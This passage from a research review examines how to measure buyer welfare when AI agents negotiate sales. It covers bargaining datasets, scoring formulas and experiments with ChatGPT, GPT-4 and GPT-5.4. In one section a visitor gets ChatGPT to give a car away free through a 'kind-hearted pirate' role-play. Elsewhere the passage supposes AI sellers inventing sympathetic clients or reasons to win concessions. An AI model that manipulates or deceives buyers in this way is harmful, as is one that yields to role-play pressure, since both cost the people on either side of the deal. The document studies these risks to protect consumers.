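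Being able to undo a choice can make people less happy with it. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), photography students chose which of their prints to keep. Those who could change their minds liked their prints less than those who could not, although students had expected the option to make no difference. A buyer who knows from the start that he can reverse the deal may therefore develop doubts he would not otherwise have had. The experimenter can reduce this problem by keeping the offer to reverse the deal secret until she makes it, and by measuring regret beforehand.

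### Surveys of consumer detriment

The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use a wider term, "consumer detriment", for the harm that consumers suffer in a market. In surveys of consumer detriment, people typically report whether they had a problem with a recent purchase, how much money and time they lost, how the problem affected them and whether they got any redress.

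Most of these questions would suit buyers who dealt with an AI seller. The man who went to collect the keyboard could report his wasted trip, and a buyer whose bicycle had a cracked frame could report the repair bill, minus any refund from the seller.

Finding the right people would be harder. A question such as "Did you buy from an AI agent?" would miss anyone who, like the keyboard buyer, thought they were writing to a person. The sample would have to come from a marketplace or shop with records of which chats were handled by software. It should also include people who left without buying and, for comparison, customers of human sellers.

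Such surveys share the main weakness of regret questionnaires, because people can report only the problems they have noticed. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 buyers each report a loss of $30 after refunds, which averages $3 per buyer across all 100. If the other 90 each unknowingly paid $25 above the midpoint, the survey would miss another $22.50 per buyer. Whether that amount counts as harm depends on the benchmark.

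### When to ask

Asking buyers questions right after they agree to a deal captures their reaction to the haggling, including any suspicion that the seller gave in too easily. They remember the conversation well and have had little time to be influenced by what other people paid. But they haven't used what they bought yet, so they can't regret a hidden fault or a purchase they turn out not to need.

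After a few weeks of use he can judge both, but by then his answer depends on the weather, his health and how often he felt like cycling, as well as on the seller's conduct. If he is angry about a flat tyre, he may also remember the agent as pushier than it was. Evaluators can address the first problem by comparing him with people who bought similar bicycles from human sellers, and the second by keeping the chat log.

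Once a buyer learns what others paid, his reported satisfaction largely reflects that comparison, but how much depends on what else he knows. Novemsky and Schweitzer gave 202 airport passengers a story in which they had bought a coin and a friend had paid either more or less than they had. Without an expert's appraisal, average satisfaction was 5.94 if the friend had paid more and 3.31 if he had paid less. When an appraiser valued the coin at $120, well above the price, the gap shrank to 7.41 against 5.80. When the appraiser valued it at only $45, the friend's price made no significant difference. A buyer who has used a bicycle for a month and knows what it is worth to him may likewise care less about a neighbour's bargain, though nobody in this experiment owned or used anything.

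An evaluator should ask all buyers about regret right after the sale and again after some use, and only then tell a random half the lowest price the seller would have accepted, because buyers can't forget that price once they hear it. If everyone is then asked about regret once more, the difference between the halves estimates how much regret buyers avoided by not knowing that price. If buyers can return the goods, the second round of questions should wait until the return period ends, since Gilbert and Ebert's students liked their prints less when they could still change their minds.

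## CraigslistBargain and other records of human bargaining

To apply these measures, researchers who build haggling software have often used negotiations from CraigslistBargain, a collection of typed conversations in which people bargain over things advertised on the classifieds site Craigslist. He, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), four years before ChatGPT appeared, to train and test their bots. Those bots are now only of historical interest, but researchers were still using the collection's adverts and target prices in 2025 and 2026.

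### Role-playing a sale

The researchers copied 1,402 adverts from Craigslist's San Francisco Bay Area site, in six categories: housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. They turned each advert into three scenarios, setting the buyer's target price at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the listing price. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play the buyers and sellers, and collected 6,682 conversations.

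Both players saw the listing price, the description and any photos, but only the buyer saw the target. They took turns writing messages. Either could enter a price for the other to accept or reject, and either could quit. The researchers encouraged the workers to embellish the item and to bargain over extras such as free delivery. Some workers also appealed to sympathy. One said the item was for a sick mother and that they couldn't pay much because they had taken time off work to care for her.

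In the paper's main example, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275, and the buyer's target is $192. The buyer asks about scratches and offers $150. The seller asks for $245 and offers free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. They settle on $225, including delivery.

### Scoring a deal by the buyer's target

He and colleagues gave the buyer a score of 1 for paying the target price and the seller a score of 1 for getting the listing price. Both score 0 at the midpoint between those two prices, and both score −1 if they make no deal. If L is the listing price, T the target, p the price paid and M the midpoint of L and T:

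- buyer's score = (M − p) / (M − T)
- seller's score = (p − M) / (L − M)

M is equally far from L and T, so the two scores always add up to zero when there is a deal. For the television:

- midpoint = ($275 + $192) / 2 = $233.50
- buyer's score = ($233.50 − $225) / ($233.50 − $192) = 8.5/41.5 = 0.20
- seller's score = −0.20

The buyer seems to have come out slightly ahead, even without counting the free delivery. But nobody knows what the television was worth to the buyer or how little the seller would have accepted, so the score cannot show who gained more. The buyer's target can't be used as their limit either, since they willingly paid $33 more.

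The true surpluses are known for the bicycle. Suppose the man's target is $140, which is 0.7 of the $200 listing price. The midpoint between the target and the listing price is then $170, and at $165 his score is 5/30, or 0.17. This score makes him appear slightly ahead, although the seller took $65 of the $80 surplus. Measured from the midpoint of the bargaining zone, the same price favours the seller by 0.31.

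The score also depends heavily on which of the three targets the researchers happened to assign.

| Target | Midpoint of target and listing price | Buyer's score at $165 | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (0.5 of the listing price) | $150 | −0.30 | $15 |
| $140 (0.7) | $170 | 0.17 | $15 |
| $180 (0.9) | $190 | 2.50 | $15 |

A higher listing price also raises the buyer's score. If the seller had listed the bicycle at $240, a target of 0.7 of the listing price would be $168 and the midpoint would be $204. The man would then score 1.08 for paying the same $165. A seller could therefore make her buyers look more successful by listing at a higher price.

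Another problem is that the penalty for failed talks can make a losing deal score better than no deal. A buyer who leaves without a deal scores −1, the same as one who pays the full listing price. With a target of $140, a buyer who pays $190 for a bicycle worth $180 to him scores −0.67, although he would have been $10 better off not buying it.

### What happened when people chatted with the bots

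He and colleagues built two kinds of bot. One composed its replies word by word. The other, the dialogue-act bots, first chose a move, such as proposing $150, and then picked a suitable sentence from the recorded conversations. Both kinds began by imitating people. The researchers then trained copies further by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and gets a reward for good results. They rewarded some copies for their own score (called utility), some for equal scores on both sides, and some for long conversations.

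The researchers put the bots online and paired each worker at random with a bot or another worker. After further training, the word-by-word bots mostly repeated a few stock sentences, so the dialogue-act bots are more informative.

| Partner | Talks that ended in a deal | Average utility | Fairness (0 is best) | Human-likeness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 91% | −0.07 | −0.14 | 4.3 |
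| Bot that only imitates people | 84% | 0.06 | −0.12 | 3.3 |
| Bot with hand-written pricing rules | 75% | 0.23 | −0.46 | 3.6 |
| Bot trained on utility | 22% | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.8 |
| Bot trained on fairness | 68% | −0.28 | −0.56 | 3.0 |
| Bot trained on length | 40% | 0.89 | −1.78 | 3.0 |

When the bot trained on utility made a deal, it got its target price on average, but it made a deal in only 22 per cent of its talks. It had learned to name a price and never move from it. He and colleagues attribute this to its training against a model of human behaviour that often gave in after a few refusals, whereas real people got annoyed.

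Its average of 1.00 almost certainly leaves out the failed talks. If each failed talk counts as −1, as it did in training, the bot's average falls to −0.56 (0.22 × 1.00 − 0.78), compared with −0.11 for the bot that only imitated people. The people who faced it scored about −1 whether or not they made a deal, while those who faced the imitating bot averaged −0.21. These averages are not in the paper, but they follow from its results.

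The bot trained on fairness scored worse on fairness than the version without that training (−0.56 against −0.12). Its negative utility means it tended to give away too much. On the bicycle with a $140 target, a utility of −0.28 would put the price $8.40 from the midpoint, in the other side's favour. One likely reason for the worse score is that a bot in the seller's role could not see the buyer's target and so did not know the midpoint. He and colleagues observed that the bot tended to wait for the buyer to name a price. The difference in fairness scores may also be partly chance, since they report significance tests only for human-likeness.

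The fairness figures have a flaw that He and colleagues do not mention. The two sides' scores in a deal are always u and −u, so they differ by 2u. In every row of the results, fairness is exactly minus twice the size of the average utility (for the bot trained on fairness, −2 × 0.28 = −0.56). The printed figures therefore match an average of the signed scores, in which deviations in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in Deng and colleagues' average price bias. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the imitating bot, at −0.12, struck even deals or overcharged some people and undercharged others.

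A bot that always sold at the midpoint could still treat buyers unfairly. On the bicycle with a $140 target, the midpoint is $170, which leaves the buyer $10 of the $80 surplus.

### Limits as evidence on buyers' welfare

He et al. used CraigslistBargain to study how to build a bot that negotiates well and sounds human, and it served that purpose well. It also remains a good source on how people ask about goods, justify offers and make concessions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether buyers gained.

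Calculating buyer surplus requires a reservation price, which the dataset doesn't include. *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains*, which documents the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, lists a "Bottomline" field for each player but describes it only as "TBD" (to be determined). In the card's example, a car charger with a listing price of $10 and a target of $7, the field is "None" for both players.

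Inferring a buyer's limit from their offers, as Freyberger and Larsen did for eBay, doesn't help either. Someone who agrees to $225 for an old television in a role-play is willing to end the game at that price, but may not be willing to spend that much of their own money.

CraigslistBargain doesn't assign the seller a cost, so He He and colleagues had to invent a lower limit for their seller bots, which they set at 0.7 of the listing price. For the bicycle, that would be $140, although its owner would accept $100. They set the buyer bots' upper limit at the listing price. The human sellers in the role-play had no limit, so when one refused an offer, nobody can tell whether she lost a worthwhile sale or rightly turned down a bad one.

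No goods changed hands in CraigslistBargain, so no one could check a worker's claim that a television was in perfect condition, and no buyer could later regret the purchase. The paper describes no bonus for getting a good price. These conditions may help explain why 91 per cent of the talks between people ended in a deal, while most of the eBay negotiations over a popular phone that Freyberger and Larsen studied did not.

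The bots also played the buyer in some conversations and the seller in others, and the published averages combine the two. When a stubborn bot is the buyer, the human seller suffers. The results therefore include no separate figure for people who bought from a bot. The researchers released the conversations from these tests, so someone else could separate the roles.

Finally, the researchers asked the workers only whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. A bot can behave like a human and still be rude, pushy or dishonest. The man who went to collect Matt Robb's keyboard might well have given Meta's agent the top score on this question.

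### How researchers use it now

Recent work mostly keeps the adverts and targets but replaces one or both human players with a language model. For instance, the instructions for one model buyer in *METRO* (2026) include a target price and eleven negotiation strategies to choose from, such as asking a question or making a counteroffer, but no maximum price.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Meta, used the dataset to train a model vendor, which bargained with a model buyer that had a private target. The vendor's reward was the sale price divided by the listing price, reduced by 10 per cent for each extra turn. The average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.55 on listings not seen in training. Jiang and colleagues report that the vendor reached better deals faster, but "better" here means better for the vendor. Without a valuation for the buyer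 or a cost for the seller, the reward can't show whether a sale was worth making.

They suggest that a firm could train an agent on real customers in the same way, by deploying it, recording outcomes such as the number of purchases, retraining it and deploying it again. An agent trained like this would get a reward for selling the bicycle at $165 to the man who valued it at $150.

Other researchers score the buyer by how far the price has moved from the seller's target towards the buyer's. *Planning with Diffusion Models for Target-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2025) uses this formula, with a score of 0 when there is no deal:

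- buyer's score = (price − seller's target) / (buyer's target − seller's target)
- for the bicycle: ($165 − $200) / ($140 − $200) = 0.58

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) applies almost the same formula to a system that plays the buyer. It counts a negotiation as a success if the two sides reach a deal within eight turns and the buyer's score is at least zero. If the seller's price in the formula is the listing price, as in the original dataset, a deal at the full listing price within eight turns counts as a success.

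The bicycle, with a listing price of $200 and a target of $140, shows what these scores have in common.

| Measure | Buyer pays $165 | Buyer pays $200 | Buyer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original buyer's score (2018) | 0.17 | −1 | −1 |
| Movement from seller's to buyer's target | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal within eight turns, score of at least zero | Success | Success | Failure |
| Price divided by listing price (vendor's reward) | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |
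| Buyer surplus, if the bicycle is worth $180 to him | $15 | −$20 | $0 |

The man would be $20 better off leaving than paying $200, but two of the four scores rate the outcomes as equal and the other two favour the sale. A model trained to play the buyer with such a score therefore scores no higher by walking away from a bad deal than by accepting it. If researchers then use that model to test AI sellers, the sellers may wrongly appear to serve buyers well.

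Researchers have also misdescribed the numbers. *AgreeMate* (2024) describes the three targets as 50, 70 and 90 per cent "off" the listing price. For a $200 bicycle, the highest target is $180, whereas 90 per cent off would be $20. Kong and colleagues write that a higher score on their measure means more benefit for the buyer, but their formula gives higher scores to higher prices. A reader who trusted that description would mistake FishBargain's higher prices for better deals for buyers.

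### Real prices without buyers

AmazonHistoryPrice, which Xia and colleagues released in 2024, uses price histories instead of the invented target. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes it as covering 930 products in 18 categories.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prints part of the record for an artificial Christmas tree. The list price was $469.99, but the average was $274.56, the lowest was $174.99 and the price in November 2023 was $196.64. An AI seller that sold the tree for $250 that month could truthfully have told the buyer that this was 47 per cent below the list price, but the price history shows that it was $53 more than the tree cost on Amazon at the time.

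This makes the dataset useful for comparing a deal with the going price. But it is a catalogue of products and contains no human bargaining. Its price histories also don't show the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept, so researchers have to derive those limits. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, uses each product's lowest, highest and average prices to set the seller's reservation price and a reference price for the buyer.

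Such limits are realistic in size, but they are still guesses. At $174.99 the shop may have made a healthy profit on the tree or sold it at a loss to clear space, and some people would pay $400 for it while others wouldn't take it for free. *The Stackelberg Speaker* reports that a better method raised a model buyer's share of the surplus from 39.8 to 56.5 per cent, but because the limits are guesses, that surplus exists only within the simulation. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) also faults the dataset for containing no human preferences, and tries to fill that gap with its own benchmark of simulated markets, AgoraBench.

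### Real money on eBay

Buyers and sellers on eBay's Best Offer platform bargain with their own money over real goods. A buyer can propose a price below the listing price, and the seller can accept, refuse or make a counteroffer. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) covers more than 88 million listings, over 25 million of which led to back-and-forth bargaining. eBay cleared the data for public release without information that identifies anyone, according to the download page, *eBay Best Offer Bargaining Data* (US National Bureau of Economic Research).

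The eBay data are better evidence than role-play of what people do when a bad price costs them money. In the published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a third of the interactions ended in immediate agreement, and most of the others ended in delay or without a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), whose simulator copies eBay's procedure, summarises other patterns in the data: more patient buyers paid less, and experienced buyers and sellers got more out of their deals. A patient and experienced AI seller might have the same advantages over an occasional buyer, but the eBay data can't confirm this because they only cover bargaining between people.

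In an earlier draft, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017) also found that people often made offers that split the difference between the two sides' positions. Such an offer can look fair but favor one side, because the positions are not the two sides' limits. If the bicycle's seller asks $200 and the man offers $110, the halfway price is $155. If she had asked $240, it would be $175. Both prices are above $140, the midpoint between their limits, and the second leaves him a gain of only $5.

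The eBay records don't include the most each buyer would have paid or the least each seller would have accepted. Freyberger and Larsen could narrow these down only by making further assumptions. The records also don't include how buyers felt. Many buyers whose offers were accepted immediately may have wondered whether they had offered too much, as people did in Galinsky and colleagues' experiments, but researchers would have had to survey them to find out.

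One related dataset does come close to recording the seller's limit. IACM's *Two new large datasets on real-world negotiations, freely available for research*, an announcement on a mailing list for conflict researchers, describes more than 250,000 sales of used cars at auction houses between 2007 and 2010. Each record contains the reserve price the seller secretly set before the auction and every offer in the bargaining that followed. A seller may accept less than her reserve price once bargaining starts, so it only approximates her limit. The buyers were wholesale businesses, which probably know the value of a car much better than a person shopping for one.

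### Points and feelings

DealOrNoDeal, a dataset of 5,808 conversations that Lewis and colleagues released in 2017, solves the valuation problem by using points instead of prices. Two people divide books, hats and balls, and each person sees only their own point values for the items. Because the researchers assign these values, they know exactly what each side gained.

He et al. also tested their bots on this game, and the results show a loss to both sides that CraigslistBargain scores can't show. When two people played, they averaged 5.5 and 5.3 points. The dialogue-act bot trained on utility averaged 3.3 points and its human partners 2.3. Its stubbornness left its partners with less than half the points they would have got playing with a person, and the bot also scored lower than a person would have.

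The game has no seller or money price, though, and includes little conversation beyond offers and nothing about the players' feelings. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) designed *CaSiNo* to include fuller conversation and the players' feelings. They also criticise CraigslistBargain because side offers such as free delivery make it hard to judge who negotiated well.

In CaSiNo, 846 people played campsite neighbours who had to divide nine packages of food, water and firewood. Each person's most wanted type was worth 5 points a package, the next 4 and the last 3. The researchers paid 8.33 cents a point, and anyone who failed to reach an agreement got the equivalent of 5 points, or 42 cents. We can therefore calculate what an agreement was worth. A person who got 18 points from one earned a bonus of $1.50, which is $1.08 more than they would have earned without an agreement.

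After each of the 1,030 conversations, the players rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. In the 396 conversations that the researchers analysed in detail, points correlated with satisfaction at 0.376 and with liking at 0.276, so they accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in satisfaction and 8 per cent in liking. Curhan and colleagues had also found only a weak link.

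Some players were satisfied with a poor result because they thought their opponent had good reasons for wanting the items. Chawla and colleagues argue that such a negotiation could still count as a success. That makes sense if the reasons are true, but an AI seller could make them up.

Players who made small talk tended to be more satisfied and to like each other more. Those who complained that a deal was unfair, or who pleaded on behalf of others, such as their children, tended to score fewer points, and so did their opponents. These are correlations, so they don't show that small talk would make buyers happier. CaSiNo also has no buyer or seller. Both players start from the same position and want some of everything, whereas a bicycle buyer faces someone who has the bicycle and knows its faults. A video taught the players to open with high demands and discuss their preferences, which few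 shoppers have practised.

### A quarrel over a basketball shirt

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) returns to buyers and sellers, but in a dispute after the sale. The buyer ordered a basketball shirt for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the shirt was correct and the sale was final. Each is told that the other posted a bad review. They can bargain over a refund, both reviews and an apology.

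The 4,061 participants, from more than 75 countries, each divided 100 points among these four issues according to what mattered to them. Their bonus, up to $3, depended on how many of those points they achieved. Suppose a buyer puts 70 points on a refund and 30 on an apology, and gets the apology and half the refund. The buyer earns 30 + 35 = 65 points and a bonus of $1.95. Without an agreement, each side would get $0.70. The participants also answered an eight-question version of the SVI, which covers all four kinds of subjective value.

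About 18 per cent of the conversations ended in an impasse, against 3.5 per cent in CaSiNo. Hale and colleagues find this remarkable because an impasse cost people part of their bonus. Some people may have correctly judged that walking away paid more, though, since it earned them $0.70 and any settlement worth fewer than 24 points earned less. But the transcripts also show anger. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers, and in the conversations that failed, sellers responded angrily and buyers became angrier.

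KODIS could help measure how an AI seller treats dissatisfied customers. It can't show whether they got a good price in the first place, because the task includes neither the shirt's price nor its value to the buyer. The points also depend on each person's own priorities, so two buyers who each score 65 may have reached very different settlements. And every participant played out the same artificial quarrel, which Hale and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

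Unlike the other records, KODIS includes some participants who dealt with an AI. If no human partner turned up within seven minutes, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took the partner's place, and the researchers implied that it was a person. The counts by country add up to 749 participants with an AI partner. Afterwards, all participants said whether they thought they had dealt with a human or an AI.

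Hale and colleagues' analysis covers only the conversations between people. Comparing these with the GPT-4 conversations could mislead, because the people who got GPT-4 had already waited seven minutes and may have taken part at quieter times of day or from different countries. GPT-4 also always wrote the first message, while in human pairs the buyer did. If buyers paired with GPT-4 felt worse treated, the cause could be the model, the wait or not writing first. An experimenter could separate these causes only by assigning partners at random and keeping everything else the same.

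## Experiments in which people bargain with an AI seller

In KODIS, people were paired with GPT-4 only if no human partner turned up in time. Other researchers have deliberately had people bargain with a language model, and some paid them according to how well they did. Few of these experiments copy an ordinary sale. The human participant may act as a shop buying stock, a supplier, or one of two players dividing points.

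### Talking ChatGPT into giving away a car

In an early experiment, reported in *Negotiating with LLMs*, Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse (2023) invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to haggle with ChatGPT 3.5 over an imaginary used car. The researchers told both sides that similar cars sold for between $10,000 and $50,000. They told the model to negotiate hard and open at $45,000, and the visitors to pay as little as possible. The 41 negotiations took place on a screen that passers-by could read, and in about a quarter of them two people played together.

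About 60 per cent of the negotiations ended in a deal. The average price was $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. Most visitors got a price between $10,000 and $30,000, some never got below $30,000, and about 10 per cent got below $10,000. One visitor got the car for free by telling the model that it was a kind-hearted pirate who had to give the car away to stop an atomic bomb from destroying the world. A person in a pre-test claimed to want the car for a holiday in Vietnam, got the price down to about $21, and then had the model deduct the value of the tyres, which left the seller owing the buyer money.

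Simpler tricks also worked. When one buyer pasted in the same complaint about a missing airbag a second time, the model cut its price from $3,000 to $2,000. Other buyers commonly gave up after the model refused two or more times to go lower. Schneider and colleagues suggest that AI sellers could widen the gap between skilled and unskilled buyers. They acknowledge that confirming this would require comparing AI sellers with human ones, since prices also vary when people haggle with each other.

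These prices are weak evidence of how well the buyers did, because nobody had a valuation for the car. The model made up the car's make and age during the chat, and buyers made up its faults. A buyer who got a low price by insisting that the airbag was missing was also getting a worse car.

The average price also seems to include the last price in talks that never closed, since the researchers' regression on prices covers all 41 talks. Schneider and colleagues spoke informally with about half the participants. Most of them said the chat felt natural, but that doesn't show whether they were happy with the deal.

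### Shops that buy from a model

*Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a sale by an AI agent. Each participant played a retailer and bargained with a supplier run by a language model over the wholesale price and quantity of stock. According to a summary by Fu and colleagues, outcomes in most conditions resembled established benchmarks for human pairs.

In the exception, the retailers bore the inventory risk, meaning they paid for goods they might not sell, and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. Here the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices and shifted surplus from the retailers to themselves.

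An invented example shows why inventory risk matters so much to a buyer. A supplier makes bicycles for $80 each, and a shop sells them for $200. The shop is equally likely to have 10 or 20 customers next season, and unsold bicycles are worthless. The shop orders 20 at a wholesale price of $120.

| Terms | Shop's surplus with 10 customers | Shop's surplus with 20 customers | Shop's average surplus | Supplier's average surplus |
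|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop pays for all 20 | −$400 | $1,600 | $600 | $800 |
| Shop pays only for those it sells | $800 | $1,600 | $1,200 | $200 |

The average joint surplus is $1,400 whether or not the shop bears the risk, but at the same wholesale price the shop gets only half as much when it does. An even split requires a wholesale price of $115 if the shop pays for all 20 bicycles, and $153.33 if it pays only for those it sells. A retailer who bears the risk needs a lower price to get the same share, and Chen and Huang's model suppliers got higher prices in one of the conditions where retailers bore it.

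Why this happened only with structured offers is less clear. Perhaps a retailer who can enter only a price and a quantity cannot explain that a slow season would leave him with a loss. That would fit the earlier experiments in which pairs who talked did better than pairs who could only submit numbers. If so, buyers may fare worse against an AI seller on a site that accepts only figures than on one where they can argue their case.

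Matching human benchmarks suggests only that the model suppliers usually treated retailers about as well as human suppliers do, which may or may not be fairly. Unlike many shoppers, a retailer can also work out what stock is worth to him from his resale price and expected demand, so praise for the goods is less likely to raise his valuation than that of someone choosing a bicycle for himself.

### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

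The experiment by Fu and colleagues involves no goods, but it compares human and AI opponents under the same rules. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka played ten rounds of a game with up to three stages. The first player proposes how to divide 100 points. If the second player refuses, the second player makes a proposal. If the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final proposal. If the second player refuses again, both get nothing.

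Delay is expensive. The first player's discount factor is 0.6 and the second player's is 0.4, so with each new stage her points keep 60 per cent of their value and his keep 40 per cent. Two players who cared only about their own points could work out the first offer backwards:

- Stage 3: she could keep all 100 points, which would be worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to her at the start.
- Stage 2: he therefore has to offer her 60, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. He keeps 40, worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 at the start.
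- Stage 1: she offers him 16 and keeps 84.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 26. One group played among themselves. The second played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and knew that the model's points would not count towards anyone's pay. The third also played against GPT-5.4, but the model's points could determine what another participant earned.

| | Human opponent | AI whose points pay nobody | AI whose points may pay a person |
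|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer made by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of first offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Average payoff of people who moved first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average payoff of people who moved second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

A buyer who responds to an AI seller's opening price is in the second player's position. Of GPT-5.4's 260 first offers, 253 were for exactly 40 points. In the bicycle sale, leaving the buyer 40 per cent of the $80 would mean a price of $148, or $8 above the midpoint. The average human offer of 41.7 points would mean $146.64, and the predicted offer of 16 points would mean $167.20. The model was about as demanding as a person and much less demanding than the 16-point prediction.

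Fu and colleagues get different results from two analyses of whether people in the second position earned less against the AI than against a person. The difference is significant in a test that compares ranks. In a regression that controls for personal characteristics, the gap is only 0.6 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it could easily be zero. The results likely differ because a typical human offer was above 40, but 8.5 per cent of the games between people ended with no deal and no points for either side. Pairs of people earned a combined average of 89.4 of the 100 available points.

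People who moved first did about 5 points better against the AI. They offered it less than they offered each other, and it still accepted 84.6 per cent of their offers in the second group.

They could have done better still. Fu and colleagues put every possible offer from 0 to 100 to the model 100 times each. It accepted 30 per cent of the time at 24 points, 62 per cent at 30, 84 per cent at 34 and 98 per cent at 38. When it refused, it usually proposed that the human take 60, worth 36 after the delay. The average payoffs from two of these offers would be:

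- offering 30: 0.62 × 70 + 0.38 × 36 = 57.1
- offering 38: 0.98 × 62 + 0.02 × 36 = 61.5

People who moved first in the second group averaged 56.3, so their calculated regret was at least 5 points. Some offered more than they needed to, and others offered so little that the model often refused.

The model's generous offers may depend heavily on its instructions. In the experiment, the model was given only the rules of the game. When Fu and colleagues separately asked it for 260 first offers, with an explanation of each, it offered 40 points only 75 per cent of the time and 16 points 10 per cent of the time. A firm would probably tell its agent to earn as much as possible, so shoppers might not get 40 per cent.

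### Less anger, but less respect

After the ten rounds, Fu and colleagues asked participants how strongly they had felt anger, disappointment, respect, trust and confusion. People who had faced the AI whose points paid nobody reported less anger and disappointment, and perhaps less confusion, than people who had faced each other, but they also felt less respected. Trust did not differ significantly, although participants who imagined job negotiations in Sondern and colleagues' study had expected to trust an AI less.

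Each participant gave one set of answers covering ten rounds in which they had usually played both roles, so the answers can't show how someone felt about a particular offer.

Fu and colleagues also looked for signs that people refused low offers to punish unfairness, even at their own expense. In the second group, all 18 refusals by people were costly, meaning that their counteroffers, if accepted, would have left them with less than they had just turned down. Between humans, this was true of 11 out of 15 refusals. The rules of the game can explain most of the difference, without any extra hostility to machines. A second player who refuses 40 points cannot gain by it, because even all 100 points at the next stage would be worth only 40 to them. GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40, so almost any refusal had to be costly.

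Those in that group who refused then offered the model an average of 19.39 points. If the model had accepted, they would have ended up with the equivalent of about 32 points, about 8 fewer than the 40 they had refused. They may have been punishing the AI, or they may have misjudged how much they would lose by waiting.

### When the agent bargains for somebody

People refused far fewer of the AI's low offers when its points could earn money for another participant. GPT-5.4 made practically the same offers in both groups, so the difference came from how people responded. Ozkes and colleagues (2024), cited by Fu and colleagues, found a similar effect in a single-offer game, where people were more willing to give up higher payoffs if an algorithm's earnings went to a human.

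The third group is a better model of a sale than the second, because an AI seller nearly always earns money for a person or a firm. Compared with people who faced each other, the third group made lower first offers (38.3 points against 41.7) but accepted more of the low offers they received (97.6 per cent against 85.3). If an AI seller mentions its owner, the owner might therefore expect buyers to make low first offers but rarely walk away.

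If the agent selling the bicycle wrote, "I'm selling this for Anna, who is moving house," the buyer probably would not open with a higher offer, because people in the experiment offered the AI about the same whether or not its points could earn someone money. But he might accept $165 when he would otherwise have refused.

Accepting raised the second player's average payoff in the game from 36.7 to 40.2 points, because he could not gain by refusing 40. In a real sale, a buyer often can gain by refusing. If the agent would have come down to $150 after a refusal, the buyer's sympathy for Anna costs him $15. If $165 was the lowest price he could have got anywhere, and he would otherwise have walked away out of annoyance, his sympathy gains him $15. Telling buyers whom the agent represents can therefore help or harm them, depending on how much lower the agent would have gone.

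The experiment is only indirect evidence about such a message. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and left them to infer that their opponent's points might also determine someone else's pay. Under this rule, participants' own bargaining had only a 50 per cent chance of determining their pay, so they had less to gain from holding out. Most participants understood the rule, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

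The person who might benefit was also a fellow participant. Buyers may feel less sympathy for a mattress company, and an agent could invent Anna to win their sympathy. An experimenter could test the effect of such a message by having the agent mention nobody, a private seller or a company, while keeping its prices and concessions the same. The difference in buyer surplus would show how much the message cost or saved the buyers.

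### Do people squeeze an AI or defer to it?

Other experiments have also found that people offer less to an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human players who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.33 points to the one labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. AI players did the same, with averages of 3.23 and 2.58. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds. If shoppers similarly offer less to AI sellers, they may keep more of the surplus than they would with a human seller.

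Such treatment also occurs outside the laboratory. *AI and Procurement* describes a field experiment in which suppliers on an online platform quoted wholesale prices to male, female and chatbot buyers. The suppliers quoted higher prices to the chatbots than to the human buyers when the chatbots gave no sign that a smart algorithm would help choose the supplier. These were businesses dealing with a bot, though, and a shopper may have less room to take advantage of a firm's trained agent.

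The evidence on refusals is mixed. Borthakur and colleagues (2025), cited by Fu and colleagues, found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a human. Fu and colleagues found no overall difference, but in the last five rounds their participants were less likely to accept a low offer from a person than from the AI. They suggest that people gradually came to see a human's low offer as deliberate but did not blame the AI in the same way. Fu and colleagues also cite Erlei and colleagues (2022), who found that many people preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. A shopper who pays more to avoid an AI seller gives up surplus before any bargaining starts.

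In Shen and Jin's (2024) experiments with imagined consumer purchases, people made smaller adjustments in their counteroffers when an algorithm rather than a person had proposed the price, which is a reason to worry about shoppers who do haggle. Participants thought the algorithm's offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

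In the bicycle sale, a buyer might respond to a $200 asking price by offering $110 to a human seller but $130 to an AI. If the two sides split the difference, he pays the person $155 and the AI $165, although the bicycle and both limits are the same. If poorer buyers defer more, they lose more, and an average over all buyers would hide this. A study of AI sellers should therefore report buyer surplus separately for richer and poorer buyers.

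These findings need not contradict each other. In a game with 100 points, everyone knows how much there is to divide, so an AI's offer adds no information about it. A shopper is often unsure what a used bicycle should cost and may treat the AI's price as a clue. This suggests games with a known total understate how much shoppers defer to AI sellers. But Shen and Jin's participants were responding to scenarios, not spending their own money, so they may have had less reason to question the price.

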